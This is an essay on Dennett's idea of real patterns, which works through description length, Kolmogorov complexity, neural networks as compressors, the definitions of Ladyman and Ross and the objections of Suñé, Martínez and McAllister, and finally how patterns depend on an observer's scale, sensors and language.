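# Observer-relative real patterns and the objectivity of learner-dependent ontologies

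## Patterns, compression and learners

In philosophy of science, a real pattern is a regularity that allows a shorter description or a better prediction of data than a point-by-point record does. Daniel Dennett developed the idea in *Real Patterns* (1991) to settle a dispute about beliefs. Some philosophers held that beliefs had to be structures in the brain, and others that beliefs did not exist. Dennett pointed to how well talk of beliefs predicts behaviour. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick comes at him, but nobody could predict this by tracing photons to his eye and neurotransmitters down to his muscles. Dennett argued that a regularity that saves so much work is real enough, whatever neuroscientists find in the brain.

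Philosophers have since applied the idea of real patterns to much more than beliefs. Tyler Millhouse, who co-edited a 2026 MIT Press volume on the idea, mentions species, star clusters, markets and mental states in an interview, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (University of Arizona College of Information Science, 2026). Philosophers disagree about what a regularity must do, besides allow data to be compressed, to count as a real pattern. James McAllister reads Dennett himself as also requiring projectability, meaning that the pattern holds beyond the data in which someone found it.

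How much a pattern shortens a description also depends on the learner. A *learner* is any human, animal or machine that forms a model from data. Learners differ in which regularities they learn easily, so if a pattern is real partly because it has a short description, which patterns are real may differ between learners.

### The striped frames

Dennett's main illustration, which does not involve minds, is a set of six small black-and-white images, which he called frames and labelled A to F. The same program made all six. It printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and starting with black, to form a row of five black squares separated by white gaps. Dennett called this pattern bar code. The program also added noise, at rates that range from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F, where nobody can see any squares. The rates are reprinted with the paper in *Emergence*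 (Bedau and Humphreys 2008).

Suppose someone has to send a frame of 900 black or white dots down a wire. The simplest way is to go through the dots in order and use one bit to record the color of each. This record is the *bitmap*, and it takes 900 bits however orderly the frame is. The sender can instead state a pattern and list the exceptions to it, for example "ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white, except at dots 57, 88 and so on". The total number of bits for the pattern and the exceptions is the *description length*.

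Dennett gives no figures for the noisier frames, but they are easy to work out if noise is an independent chance p that any given dot flips to the other colour. The best code for the exceptions then needs, on average, 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the binary entropy of the noise rate. H is 0 when there is no noise. It reaches 1 at p = 0.5, where the colour of the stripe gives no hint about the colour of the dot.

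| Frame | Noise rate | Flipped dots, on average | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on the bitmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

Describing the stripes takes another eight bits, one for the first colour and seven for the width, if the sender and receiver have agreed beforehand to describe frames as stripes. This brings the total to about 81 bits for frame D and about 908 for frame F, which fits Dennett's remark that a bar-code description of F would on average be trivially longer than the bitmap.

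Whether a description is shorter than the bitmap can depend on how it codes the exceptions. A sender who numbers the flipped dots needs about ten bits to pick out one dot among 900. The exceptions in frame D then take about 90 bits, well below the bitmap's 900. Those in frame B take about 900, which eliminates the saving, and those in frame A take about 2,250, although anyone can see the squares there. So a failed attempt at compression does not show that there was no pattern. Dennett allows for this when he writes that a pattern exists if some description is more efficient than the bitmap, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

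He also rules out shortening the message by naming the frames and sending only the letter F. The receiver needs a system that works for any frame that might turn up, and there are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots. Names for all of them would take up to 900 bits each, as many as the bitmap.

The squares are obvious to people because the human visual system has built-in edge detectors. Dennett imagines breaking the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and writing each group as a hexadecimal digit (0 to 9, then A to F). He says a reader would be hard pressed to tell the result from a random series, which is perhaps a little strong. With black as 1, a clean stretch of stripes reads FFC00 FFC00. Noise at 10% alters about a third of the digits, so more than half are still F or 0, compared with one in eight in a random series. Someone who counted digits would notice the difference, though someone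 who glanced at the page might well not. The number of bits to be saved is the same whether or not the reader notices. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that people miss, and that these patterns "would be there all along, but just invisible to us."

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures how far data can be compressed. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the data. A program that prints "01" ten times can be short, and it barely grows as the number of repetitions increases. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, on whom Dennett relies, defined a random string as one that no program shorter than the string itself can print. Data that looks random to everyone can still have a short program. Dennett's noise came from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output merely looks random, so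 even frame F might have a program shorter than 900 bits if the generator is compact enough. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, avoided this problem by recreating most of the frames with true random numbers. Description length also depends on the choice of language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a description can be short under one code and very long under another.

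No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so people who compare models in practice use a two-part description length: the bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, works through the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit per error for convenience. The model "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12 bits. The model "repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Quoting the string takes 16. He correctly picks the 10-bit model as the best of the three. But the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, so a model he does not list describes it without error in 8 bits. Comparing description lengths therefore identifies only the best model among those someone has tried. At the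 higher rate per error used for the striped frames, only the unlisted model would be shorter than quoting the string.

Splitting the description in two also helps distinguish structure from randomness. A random string has the highest Kolmogorov complexity for its length, yet it has no structure. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) therefore separates the bits that specify the model from the bits that encode whatever the model leaves out, and looks for structure only in the model bits.

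### A trained network is a compressor

Nobody has to write a pattern down as a rule in order to save bits with it. A system that only predicts will do. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain the standard method, arithmetic coding. The encoder begins with the interval from 0 to 1. A predictor gives a probability to each symbol that might come next, the encoder cuts the interval into slices of proportional size, and it keeps the slice of the symbol that does come. In their worked example the letter A has probability 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45, and the next letter shrinks it to 0.09–0.36. At the end the encoder sends a short binary fraction that picks out the final interval, and a receiver with the same predictor retraces the steps. A well-predicted symbol hardly narrows the interval, and a wide interval takes few digits to pick out.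 To within a bit or two, the message has length

−Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the predictor gave to each symbol in view of the ones before it.

For frame B, the formula gives 422 bits, the same as the list of exceptions. A predictor that gives each dot a 90% probability of matching the stripes needs 0.15 bits for each of the 810 dots that match and 3.32 bits for each of the 90 that do not. The equivalence also holds in the other direction. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) notes that any lossless compressor implicitly defines a probability model of its data, in which shorter codes correspond to higher probabilities. Engineers minimise the same kind of sum when they train a language model to predict text.

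Delétang and colleagues tested this on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech. Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed the photographs to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A small network with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed text well, to 17.0%, but its code for the photographs was more than twice as long as the photographs. It could not exploit the regularities that Chinchilla used to compress them.

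Those percentages leave out the bits needed to describe the pattern, which in this case is the network. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla occupies 140 gigabytes, so the full description of one gigabyte of text is about 140 times longer than the text. If we count the parameters this way, large networks compress nothing until the data run to terabytes. Prequential coding is a more lenient way to count, because the sender never transmits the parameters. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a first batch of data, both train on it in the same way, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network. They repeat this until all the data are sent. The early batches take more bits than they would have with the finished network, and this excess, called the regret, is the number of bits spent on learning the pattern. *Does Compression Imply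 Generalization?* (2026) proves that the regret is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. That length is relative to the parameters that the training procedure tends to produce, so the number of bits counted for the pattern already depends on the learner.

### What a learner brings, and what it ends up with

A learner's *architecture* is the part of its design that training does not change. Delétang and colleagues' small networks take in 2,048 bytes at a time, whereas gzip, an ordinary file compressor, can look back over 32 kilobytes. If an unfamiliar passage recurs word for word after 10,000 bytes, gzip can use the first occurrence to encode the repeat in fewer bytes, but the small networks cannot, however long they train.

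An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to settle on some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Given 1, 2, 4, one learner continues with 8 (doubling) and another with 7 (adding one, then two, then three). People also have inductive biases. According to Wolfram Science, they easily see that an image is repetitive but find it very hard to tell that one is nested, with the same design inside itself at smaller and smaller sizes, and many standard compression methods share this weakness. Part of a neural network's bias comes from its architecture. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes this bias in terms of code length, where a hypothesis gets a short code if a large volume of the network's possible parameter settings expresses it, because a rough description of the parameters is then enough to convey the hypothesis.

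A *representation* is the internal activity, usually a vector (a list of numbers), by which a model encodes an input. A network trained on photographs might turn a picture of a dog into a few hundred numbers, close to those for other pictures of dogs. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model that encodes photographs compactly should come to encode objects and their parts, because objects are what recurs in photographs.

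The *ontology* of a learner is the set of objects, kinds and variables in which it models the world. In an example Dennett takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks insects one by one, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are, and both animals eat well. The bird's ontology includes individual insects that can be counted, while the anteater treats ants more like a mass, as English speakers treat sand.

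Human beings also belong on this list of learners. Gładziejewski argues that people acquire their everyday ontology by extracting patterns from sensory data, as their brains work to minimize prediction error. He relies on a contested reading of the neuroscience, on which the brain literally builds internal models. If he is right, the comparison between people and trained networks can be taken literally.

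Is a pattern less real if only some learners can find it? And when learners of different designs find the same patterns, is it because they have found the world's own structure, or because they share data, training objectives and inputs that people selected? The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, is an optimistic answer to the second question.

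This matters to anyone who hopes to understand an AI system's concepts in human terms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also treats interpretation in terms of description length, counting both the length of the model's representation through its parts and the length of the mapping that interprets those parts. That mapping could be about as short as a dictionary if the network's ontology matches the human one, but otherwise it may need so many exceptions that it is hardly better than listing the parameters one by one. Whether a translation that works for one network carries over to the next may depend on why networks agree. If they agree because any good predictor has to capture the same structure, the translation will probably carry over, even to designs quite unlike today's. But if they agree because they have all learned from text and pictures that people made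 and chose, it could fail on the first system that learns from something else.

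## What makes a pattern real

Dennett gives two tests for a real pattern, compression and prediction. A pattern passes the first if some description that uses it is shorter than a bitmap of the data. It passes the second if someone who uses it to bet on new data does better than chance.

The tests usually agree, because a good predictor is also a good compressor, but they can disagree when there are few data. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, on average one of them will get ten heads. "All heads" is shorter than a list of that person's ten results, yet anyone who bets on an eleventh head wins only half the time. Stripes with 47% noise help with prediction but not compression. Someone who bets on the stripes wins 53% of the time, but in a frame of 900 dots, describing the stripes takes eight bits and shortens the list of exceptions by only about two. The description would save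 bits overall only in frames of more than about 3,100 dots.

Whether a pattern is real does not depend on actual observers, since the shorter description only has to exist. Dennett still ties patterns to possible observers. He thinks the phrase "indiscernible pattern" is nearly self-contradictory, because a pattern is by definition something an observer might recognise. He uses compressibility to make "discernible in principle" precise.

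More than one pattern in the same data can be real. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses the stripes of frame E, which are easy to calculate but wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because he can make more bets in the time Brown spends calculating. Counting bits does not settle the argument in general. Over 900 dots Brown saves about 570 bits on exceptions, so his description is shorter only if his rule takes fewer bits than that to state. Even if it takes slightly more, both descriptions are shorter than the bitmap, so both patterns are real.

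Dennett applies this to beliefs. Two people might interpret the same woman's behaviour differently, each predict it well for years, and still disagree about whether she will kill herself. He holds that there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation right. The tests still exclude some patterns, such as those astrologers see in events. According to Dennett, nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

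Early in the paper Dennett calls his position "mild realism". At the end he declines to say whether it is a kind of realism or instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe anything real. He thinks the position is clearer than either label.

### Usefulness

David Wallace's *Everett and Structure* (2002) replaced the count of bits with a broader standard. Wallace was defending the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, and he needed to explain how cats and tigers can exist although no axiom of physics mentions them. Under what he calls Dennett's Criterion, a tiger is a pattern, and it is real if theories that include tigers are useful enough, mainly in how much they explain and how reliably they predict.

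Predicting a tiger's hunt from its molecules would require solving about 10³⁵ simultaneous equations. A zoologist who thinks in terms of tigers, deer and camouflage can predict the hunt in practice, though with occasional mistakes. Wallace adds that the molecular calculation would not explain the hunt even if someone could do it, because most of the molecular detail is irrelevant. An animal with the same strengths and appetites would hunt in the same way whatever it was made of.

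Usefulness comes in degrees. Physicists describe the vibrations of a crystal as a gas of particles called phonons, although the crystal consists only of atoms. Experimenters can create phonons, detect them by scattering neutrons off them and in some cases time their flight, and Wallace says that we have no better evidence for the particles usually called real. The description is useful as long as phonons last much longer than, say, the time they take to cross the crystal. The faster they decay, the less useful it is, but there is no exact decay rate at which phonons stop being real. Wallace compares this to the lack of an exact point where a valley ends and a mountain begins.

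An obvious objection is that usefulness depends on the user, and a being with enormous computing power might have little use for zoology. Wallace partly answers this by appealing to explanation. He cites Dennett's case of alien scientists who can predict what every atom in a human being will do. If they did not know that talk of beliefs allows much simpler predictions, they would still be missing something. That seems right, but it does not entirely remove the dependence on the observer, since what counts as a good explanation may also vary with who wants it.

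Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, raises a different problem by asking what the word "real" adds to the criterion. Scientists who rely on the useful patterns do the same science whether or not they call them real. He solves this by separating the mathematics of a theory from the words people put it in. A small sealed box of water contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and a full description of them takes six numbers for each atom. Fluid dynamics describes the same water with a few smooth functions for properties such as density and temperature. Physicists can derive its equations from those for the atoms, given some assumptions about the starting state, and whether the derivation works does not depend on anyone's purposes. People can choose how to put the result into words, for instance whether to treat mass or density as the basic property, and usefulness is a reasonable guide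 to that choice.

So for physics, Wallace can say that the structure exists however we describe it, and that only the description is partly a matter of convenience. He is more tentative about other sciences, whose theories rely much more on ordinary language. Beliefs, which Dennett began with, are therefore among the harder cases for this solution.

### Ladyman and Ross's definition

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They wanted fewer real patterns than Dennett seems to allow, and they did not want a pattern's reality to depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. On their definition a pattern is real if and only if

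- it is projectible;
- it has a model that carries information about some data, in an encoding of lower logical depth than the bitmap of those data; and
- no physically possible device could calculate those data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Abel Suñé and Manolo Martínez explain the terms of the definition one by one, beginning with projection. Data x project data y if one can calculate y from x. For example, the positions and velocities of the planets today project their positions next year through an equation for gravity. The equation is *projectible* because it also works for many starting positions that nobody has observed. Ladyman and Ross require many unobserved cases to exclude a rule like "given x, print y". Suñé and Martínez doubt that this is enough, because someone could combine a thousand such rules into one long table.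 They would exclude the table by requiring that the computer doing the calculation be very simple.

The definition refers to a model because scientists may have no direct access to the pattern itself, for example if it is inside the Sun.

The *logical depth* of a string is the number of steps its shortest program takes to print it. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of that program, and the two can differ greatly. A short program can print the first million digits of π, but it has to do a lot of arithmetic first. A program that prints a million random digits has to contain them all, but it only needs to copy them out.

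Dennett's discussion of the Game of Life suggests why computing time might matter. Life is a grid of cells that are on or off, and one rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that changes shape at each tick and returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. The starting state and the rule fix everything that happens on the grid, so a description in terms of gliders may save no bits, but it saves a lot of computing time, which program length alone doesn't measure. To find where a glider will be after 4,000 ticks, a computer that applies the rule has to update about 25 cells 4,000 times. Someone who knows about gliders can divide 4,000 by four and conclude that it will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally, provided nothing is in the way.

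The last condition on the list is meant to secure *non-redundancy*. Suñé and Martínez state as a principle that an ontology should include all and only the patterns that someone needs to reconstruct the data without loss. The condition is restricted to physically possible devices. An imaginary computer of unlimited power could calculate what a tiger does from its atoms, which might make tigers redundant. If no such computer could exist, that calculation is not a reason to leave tigers out of the ontology.

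### A redundant pattern that passes

Suñé and Martínez argue that the definition does not rule out redundant patterns. They first simplify it by replacing logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity, a change they say does not affect their example. In the simplified version, a pattern is real if it carries some information about the data and no simpler pattern is enough to calculate all of the data.

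They then construct a dataset D from three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of 200 megabytes each. Joined together, these form a 600-megabyte string A, and D is A written twice. They also construct a string Q, which is A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of random digits unrelated to D. For each string, the table gives the length of the shortest program that prints D when it can use that string as an input.

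| Available string | Its length | Shortest program for D |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 600 MB |
| A | 600 MB | about 54 bytes |
| A₁ | 200 MB | about 400 MB |
| Q | 400 MB | about 400 MB |

The program for D is as short with Q available as with A₁, because it can discard the second half of Q. So Q carries information about D. Q is also only 400 megabytes long, and nothing under about 600 megabytes is enough to calculate all of D. Q therefore counts as a real pattern even though half of it is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, any real pattern padded with noise still counts as real as long as its total length stays below about 600 megabytes.

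The trouble arises because a pattern needs only some information about the data to meet the definition, while a rival must yield all of the data to make that pattern redundant. Q allows every calculation that A₁ allows, and the definition does not require every part of a pattern to contribute. This answers a defender of Ladyman and Ross who might object that Q's random half is not projectible.

In the replacement that Suñé and Martínez propose, a rival P makes a pattern Q dispensable for a dataset D if

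K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q),

where K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that prints D with P available. The equation means that once P is available, Q does not shorten the program any further. The inequality means that P is the simpler of the two. A pattern is real if there is at least one dataset that it carries information about and for which no rival makes it dispensable. This eliminates Q, because A₁ is simpler and contains everything Q contributes.

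The replacement solves the problem of padding but not that of overlap. A passes the new test, but so does A₁, because no simpler string contains all of A₁'s information about D. The first half of A₁ passes too. Suñé and Martínez accept A₁ as real, since researchers who had discovered only that A₁ occurs twice would have learned something valuable. But anyone who has accepted A no longer needs A₁ to reconstruct D. The new definition therefore still admits patterns that their principle would exclude, because it compares each pattern with simpler ones and doesn't test whether the ontology as a whole needs it.

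Suñé and Martínez point out another limit, which is that anyone can make a random string count as a real pattern by writing it twice and calling the result a dataset. They answer that the data must come from actual research, but leave open what exactly that requires. Holly Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, calls such examples philosophically perverse patterns and argues that the bare definition of a pattern was never supposed to rule substantive examples in or out. If she is right, contrived examples are less of a problem for the general idea of a real pattern than for Ladyman and Ross, who offered their definition as a way to limit how many patterns count as real.

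### The length of an interpretation

All these definitions apply to data that someone has already recorded in some set of variables. Tyler Millhouse criticises compressibility as a criterion on related grounds in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett treats a high-level model, such as one that mentions beliefs, as a compressed version of a system's fine-grained behaviour. Millhouse argues that data scientists' practice complicates this view and undermines the usual justification for calling such patterns real.

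One difficulty with the compression test is that it depends on an earlier step of interpretation. Suppose a man ducks when a brick comes at him. If we know he believes that a brick is about to hit him, we can predict that he will duck, but we learn almost nothing about where each of his molecules will go. A complete record of the molecules would therefore be almost as long with the belief as without it. The belief saves a large share of the bits only in a record already written in terms of actions, such as ducking and running, and to write that record, someone must first interpret a mass of moving molecules as a man who ducks.

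Millhouse's own test, summarised in a Santa Fe Institute research brief, measures how complicated that step is. A claim that a physical system has a certain pattern comes with an interpretation, a program that translates states of the system into states of the pattern. The shorter the program can be while still translating faithfully, the more real the pattern is in that system.

To read a game off a chess computer, a program needs a short table showing which memory locations stand for which squares and which codes stand for which pieces. The same table works for every game. Someone could also interpret a wall clock as playing chess, by pairing each minute with a position on the board. But a program that read this game off the clock would have to list the positions one by one or contain a chess program of its own, so the chess would be in the interpretation rather than in the clock.

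This comparison also shows that the test is weak for simple patterns, which a short program can generate without relying on the system. A clock that counts minutes can easily be interpreted as a device that alternates between black and white, since the program only has to check whether the minute is odd or even. A short interpretation is therefore better evidence for a complicated pattern than for a simple one. The test also presupposes an accurate description of the physical states to be interpreted, so it cannot show which patterns are real at the lowest level of description.

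### The argument that every pattern is real

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no criterion can separate real patterns from nonreal ones, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He calls a pattern real if it is evidence of some structure in the world that caused it. He begins from the fact that any dataset can be written as any pattern of the same length plus a remainder. The data 3, 1, 4, 1 are the pattern 1, 2, 3, 4 plus the remainder 2, −1, 1, −3. They are equally the pattern 5, 5, 5, 5 plus the remainder −2, −4, −1, −4.

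Scientists split up data in several ways at once. Oceanographers measuring the height of the sea surface find that it bulges by about 20 kilometres at the equator compared with the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. The sea also stands some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. At the Panama Canal, the sea is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end than at the Atlantic end, partly because of tides, currents and the saltiness of the water. Someone who studies the bulge can treat the smaller differences as noise.

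McAllister wants a criterion for which of the infinitely many possible patterns are real, but he allows none that presupposes what the world contains or depends on a human choice. A rule that real patterns have less than 10% noise fails because the 10% figure is only a convention. He thinks prediction fails as a criterion for the same reason. Suppose a pattern fits one dataset with 20% noise and the next with 30%. McAllister takes this as a reason to revise the estimate of the noise, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to call the pattern unreal because the noise exceeded 20%.

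He applies the same two restrictions to Ladyman and Ross. Their reference to physically possible devices relies on current physics, which he thinks is circular in an inquiry into what exists. Ladyman and Ross would probably reject this restriction, since they think current science is the right place to start. McAllister also objects that their definition allows only one real pattern per dataset, and that they don't justify this limit. He seems to have misread the definition, which excludes a pattern only if a rival yields all the data. As Suñé and Martínez point out, the patterns scientists study are almost always partial. Geneticists study stretches of DNA in which a certain pair of bases is unusually common, but nobody could reconstruct a genome from the locations of those stretches. The definition excludes too few candidates when patterns are partial, as the case of Q shows.

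The objection about arbitrary thresholds has a good answer, because nobody chose the point at which a pattern stops saving bits. Dennett's stripes take eight bits to state, so in a frame of 900 dots they save bits overall as long as the noise stays below about 44%. A pattern that takes 400 bits to state saves bits only if the noise stays below about 13%. Both figures follow from the number of bits needed to state the pattern and the size of the frame. For prediction, the corresponding threshold is chance. If the stripes have 20% noise in one frame and 30% in the next, bets based on the stripes still win 70% of the time. A dot-by-dot copy of a random frame, used as a pattern, matches only about half the dots in the next random frame.

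Most of McAllister's patterns fail by this standard, because data can always be split into a pattern and a remainder but doing so seldom saves bits. If the pattern is a random string of 900 dots and the frame is also random, the string takes 900 bits to state and the remainder takes about another 900, which makes the description about twice as long as the bitmap. Short patterns rarely help either. There are so few short descriptions that, whatever code people agree on beforehand, fewer than one in 500,000 of all possible frames can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

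Someone still has to decide what to record in the bitmap and which programming language to use, and changing the language can add or remove a fixed number of bits. These choices can move the break-even point for a particular pattern, but they do not make every pattern pass.

McAllister also imagines a dataset that contains every observation scientists will ever make. Nothing would be left to predict, and he thinks the order in which people made the observations could hardly determine what is real. He is right about the order, but the compression test would still work without predictions, because a pattern tailored to part of this dataset would take about as many bits to state as it saved.

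He also has a positive argument, that the world causes all the variation in a dataset and so must cause every component of it, including any pattern that anyone picks out. This does not follow. A measurement of 7 can be written as 1,000 minus 993, but whatever caused the measurement did not thereby cause the 1,000, which someone chose later. Similarly, someone can make up a string of heights, subtract it from the oceanographers' data and call it a pattern in the sea. If they make up a different string, the remainder changes to compensate, but the sea does not change.

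McAllister's best example is the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere adds to the spectra of stars. Astronomers studying the stars disregarded these lines until Elizabeth Griffin used the old records to trace ozone levels through the twentieth century. This shows that noise for one purpose can be a pattern for another. But the ozone lines are regular enough to predict, so they pass Dennett's tests, and they don't support the claim that a pattern can be real without shortening the description of the data. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2011), McAllister concluded that the world must contain all possible structures, but in 2026 he offers a similar claim only as a hunch.

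The reply about zero saving does not answer one of his arguments. A cause may produce the pattern that best compresses the data, but when the same cause operates alongside different causes, another pattern may compress the new data best. For example, suppose Dennett's program prints a striped frame with its five black bars and no noise, and a second machine flips 450 chosen dots so that solid black rows alternate with solid white ones. The rows describe the resulting frame perfectly in a few bits. The bars match exactly half of the dots and save no bits, even though the program printed them just as before.

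A saving in bits therefore does not prove that a particular cause was at work, and a pattern that saves no bits may still have had a cause. McAllister argues for the stronger conclusion that the compression test can select a pattern that nothing in the world caused. His example does not establish this, because the program and the second machine together caused the rows.

Dennett can accept the weaker conclusion, since he never required a real pattern to match the process behind it. He made a second set of frames by scattering black dots around five vertical lines. A computer then repeatedly picked three dots in a column and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although nothing in the process specified ten black dots followed by ten white ones. Dennett argues that even someone who knows these frames were made differently can rationally describe them as bar code too.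 Finding out how the bars formed requires further evidence, such as an experiment that changes one suspected cause and leaves the others alone.

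## Ways a pattern can depend on an observer

Dennett ties patterns to possible observers, Wallace's standard of usefulness depends on users, and counting bits requires choosing a language. This dependence alone does not make the reality of a pattern a matter of opinion. Many ordinary properties are *observer-relative*, meaning that they hold in relation to a kind of observer or user, without being matters of opinion.

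Eucalyptus leaves are edible for koalas but poisonous to people, even those who believe they can live on them. Window glass is transparent to visible light but blocks the infrared that a thermal camera detects. The statement "glass is transparent" is incomplete rather than subjective, because once someone names a wavelength, it is true or false for everyone, including blind people. But if two people disagree about whether eucalyptus smells pleasant, neither has to be mistaken.

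In *Natural Kinds as Real Patterns*, Creţu distinguishes being objective from being independent of minds. People can classify flags objectively because they can agree on clear criteria and check each other's results, but flags would not exist if people did not treat certain pieces of cloth as flags. Whether something is edible, by contrast, depends on digestion and not on what anyone thinks.

A pattern can depend on an observer's scale, sensors, tolerance for noise, description language, computing power and interests. For each of these, we can ask what has to be specified, as with the wavelength, and whether there is still room for disagreement once it is.

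### Scale

Ladyman and Ross hold that a claim about what exists should specify a scale at which someone could measure nature. In their examples, there are no cats at the quantum scale and no mountains at astrophysical scales. Scale can also mean the number of parts. An economy of two people has no cross-elasticities of demand, which measure how the price of one good affects sales of another.

Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the best laboratory vacuum contains more atoms per cubic metre than the gases that astronomers study. Whether a region contains a gas depends on scale, because particles behave collectively as a gas only if they collide often while crossing the region. In a cloud with one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, an atom travels very roughly 10¹³ metres between collisions, but the cloud may be thousands of times wider than that. In a laboratory vacuum a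 thousand times denser, an atom would travel about 10¹⁰ metres between collisions, so it hits the chamber wall first.

An astronomer can call the cloud a gas and an experimenter can call the denser chamber empty, and both are right. If they specify the size of the region, which is not a fact about either of them, they have nothing left to disagree about. Observers matter only because people's size and lifespan make some scales much easier for them to study than others.

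In *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, Ladyman and Lorenzetti use scale to answer an objection from the philosopher Juha Saatsi. Newton's theory treats gravity as a force and general relativity does not, so someone who believes in whatever a successful theory mentions seems to contradict themselves. They reply that the two theories describe reality at different scales. This reply works well for cats and quarks but less well for gravity, because general relativity also covers the scales at which Newton's theory succeeds. For example, it correctly predicts the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, where Newton's theory is wrong by 43 arcseconds a century. At those scales, which theory someone needs depends on how much error they will tolerate. The claim that Newtonian gravity is a real pattern in planetary orbits therefore has to specify an accuracy as well as a scale.

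### Sensors and noise

Sensors affect which patterns an observer notices. Dennett remarks that people immediately see mirror symmetry about a vertical line but often miss it when the picture is tilted a few degrees, even though specifying the tilt takes only a few extra bits. Training has a similar effect. Chess experts who glance at a position from a real game can recall it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces are in random positions. Novices find both boards equally hard to recall. The order in the real position is there for novices too, and it is a fact about the two groups that experts detect it more easily.

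Sensors matter more when they determine what goes into the bitmap. If an ordinary camera and a thermal camera photograph a wall with a hot pipe behind the plaster, the thermal image may contain a bright stripe that the ordinary image lacks. A claim about the stripe has to specify which image it is about, and then it is true or false for everyone.

An observer with only one kind of sensor might worry that the sensor produces the pattern. Scientists deal with this by looking for the same thing with several independent kinds of measurement, which Ladyman calls triangulation. Henri Poincaré accepted that atoms exist after Jean Perrin showed that different processes gave matching figures for the number of atoms. Ladyman notes that nobody can triangulate a glider in the Game of Life, because there is only one kind of data about the grid.

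Tolerance for noise affects which patterns count as the same. Dennett describes three attitudes to frame A, which has 25% noise. Someone who wants an exact copy must list the exceptions, which brings the description to about 738 bits. Someone who cares how noisy the frame is, but not where the noise falls, can send "stripes with 25% noise". This takes about 14 bits if the rate is a whole percentage up to 50. Someone who doesn't care about the noise can send "stripes" in eight bits. Frames A and C show the same pattern under the last two attitudes but not under the first.

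Science relies heavily on such tolerance. Ladyman points out that the gas laws use three quantities to describe systems with about 10²³ degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying), and nobody can work out the molecules' positions from the pressure. But tolerance does not create a pattern where there is none. Someone who accepts 50% noise could find stripes in frame F, but they could find stripes, or any other pattern, just as well in any random frame.

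### Two observers who both win

The description language matters when we compare Dennett's two bettors. Suppose that Jones bets on the stripes in frame B and is wrong about 10% of the dots, while Brown has found enough order in the noise to be wrong about only 5%. At even odds and a dollar a dot, Jones makes 80 cents per bet on average and Brown makes 90, so Jones earns more if he places more than nine bets for every eight of Brown's.

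Both men have to describe the stripes, so we can leave those eight bits out of the comparison. Brown also has to state the rule he found in the noise.

| Description of the 900 dots | Bits for Brown's rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's | 0 | 422 | 422 |
| Brown's, if his rule takes 150 bits | 150 | 258 | 408 |
| Brown's, if his rule takes 170 bits | 170 | 258 | 428 |

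Brown's description is shorter than Jones's if Brown's rule takes 150 bits to state, but longer if it takes 170. The choice of language alone could account for that difference. If Brown's rule involves prime numbers, he can state it more briefly in a language with a built-in test for primes than in one where he has to define them. Which description is shorter also depends on the amount of data. With an eleventh row of ninety dots, Brown's would be shorter even if his rule took 170 bits.

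So the claim that Brown has the shorter description is incomplete until someone specifies the language and the data. Anyone can then check it by arithmetic. Either way, both patterns are real, because all three totals are well below 900 bits.

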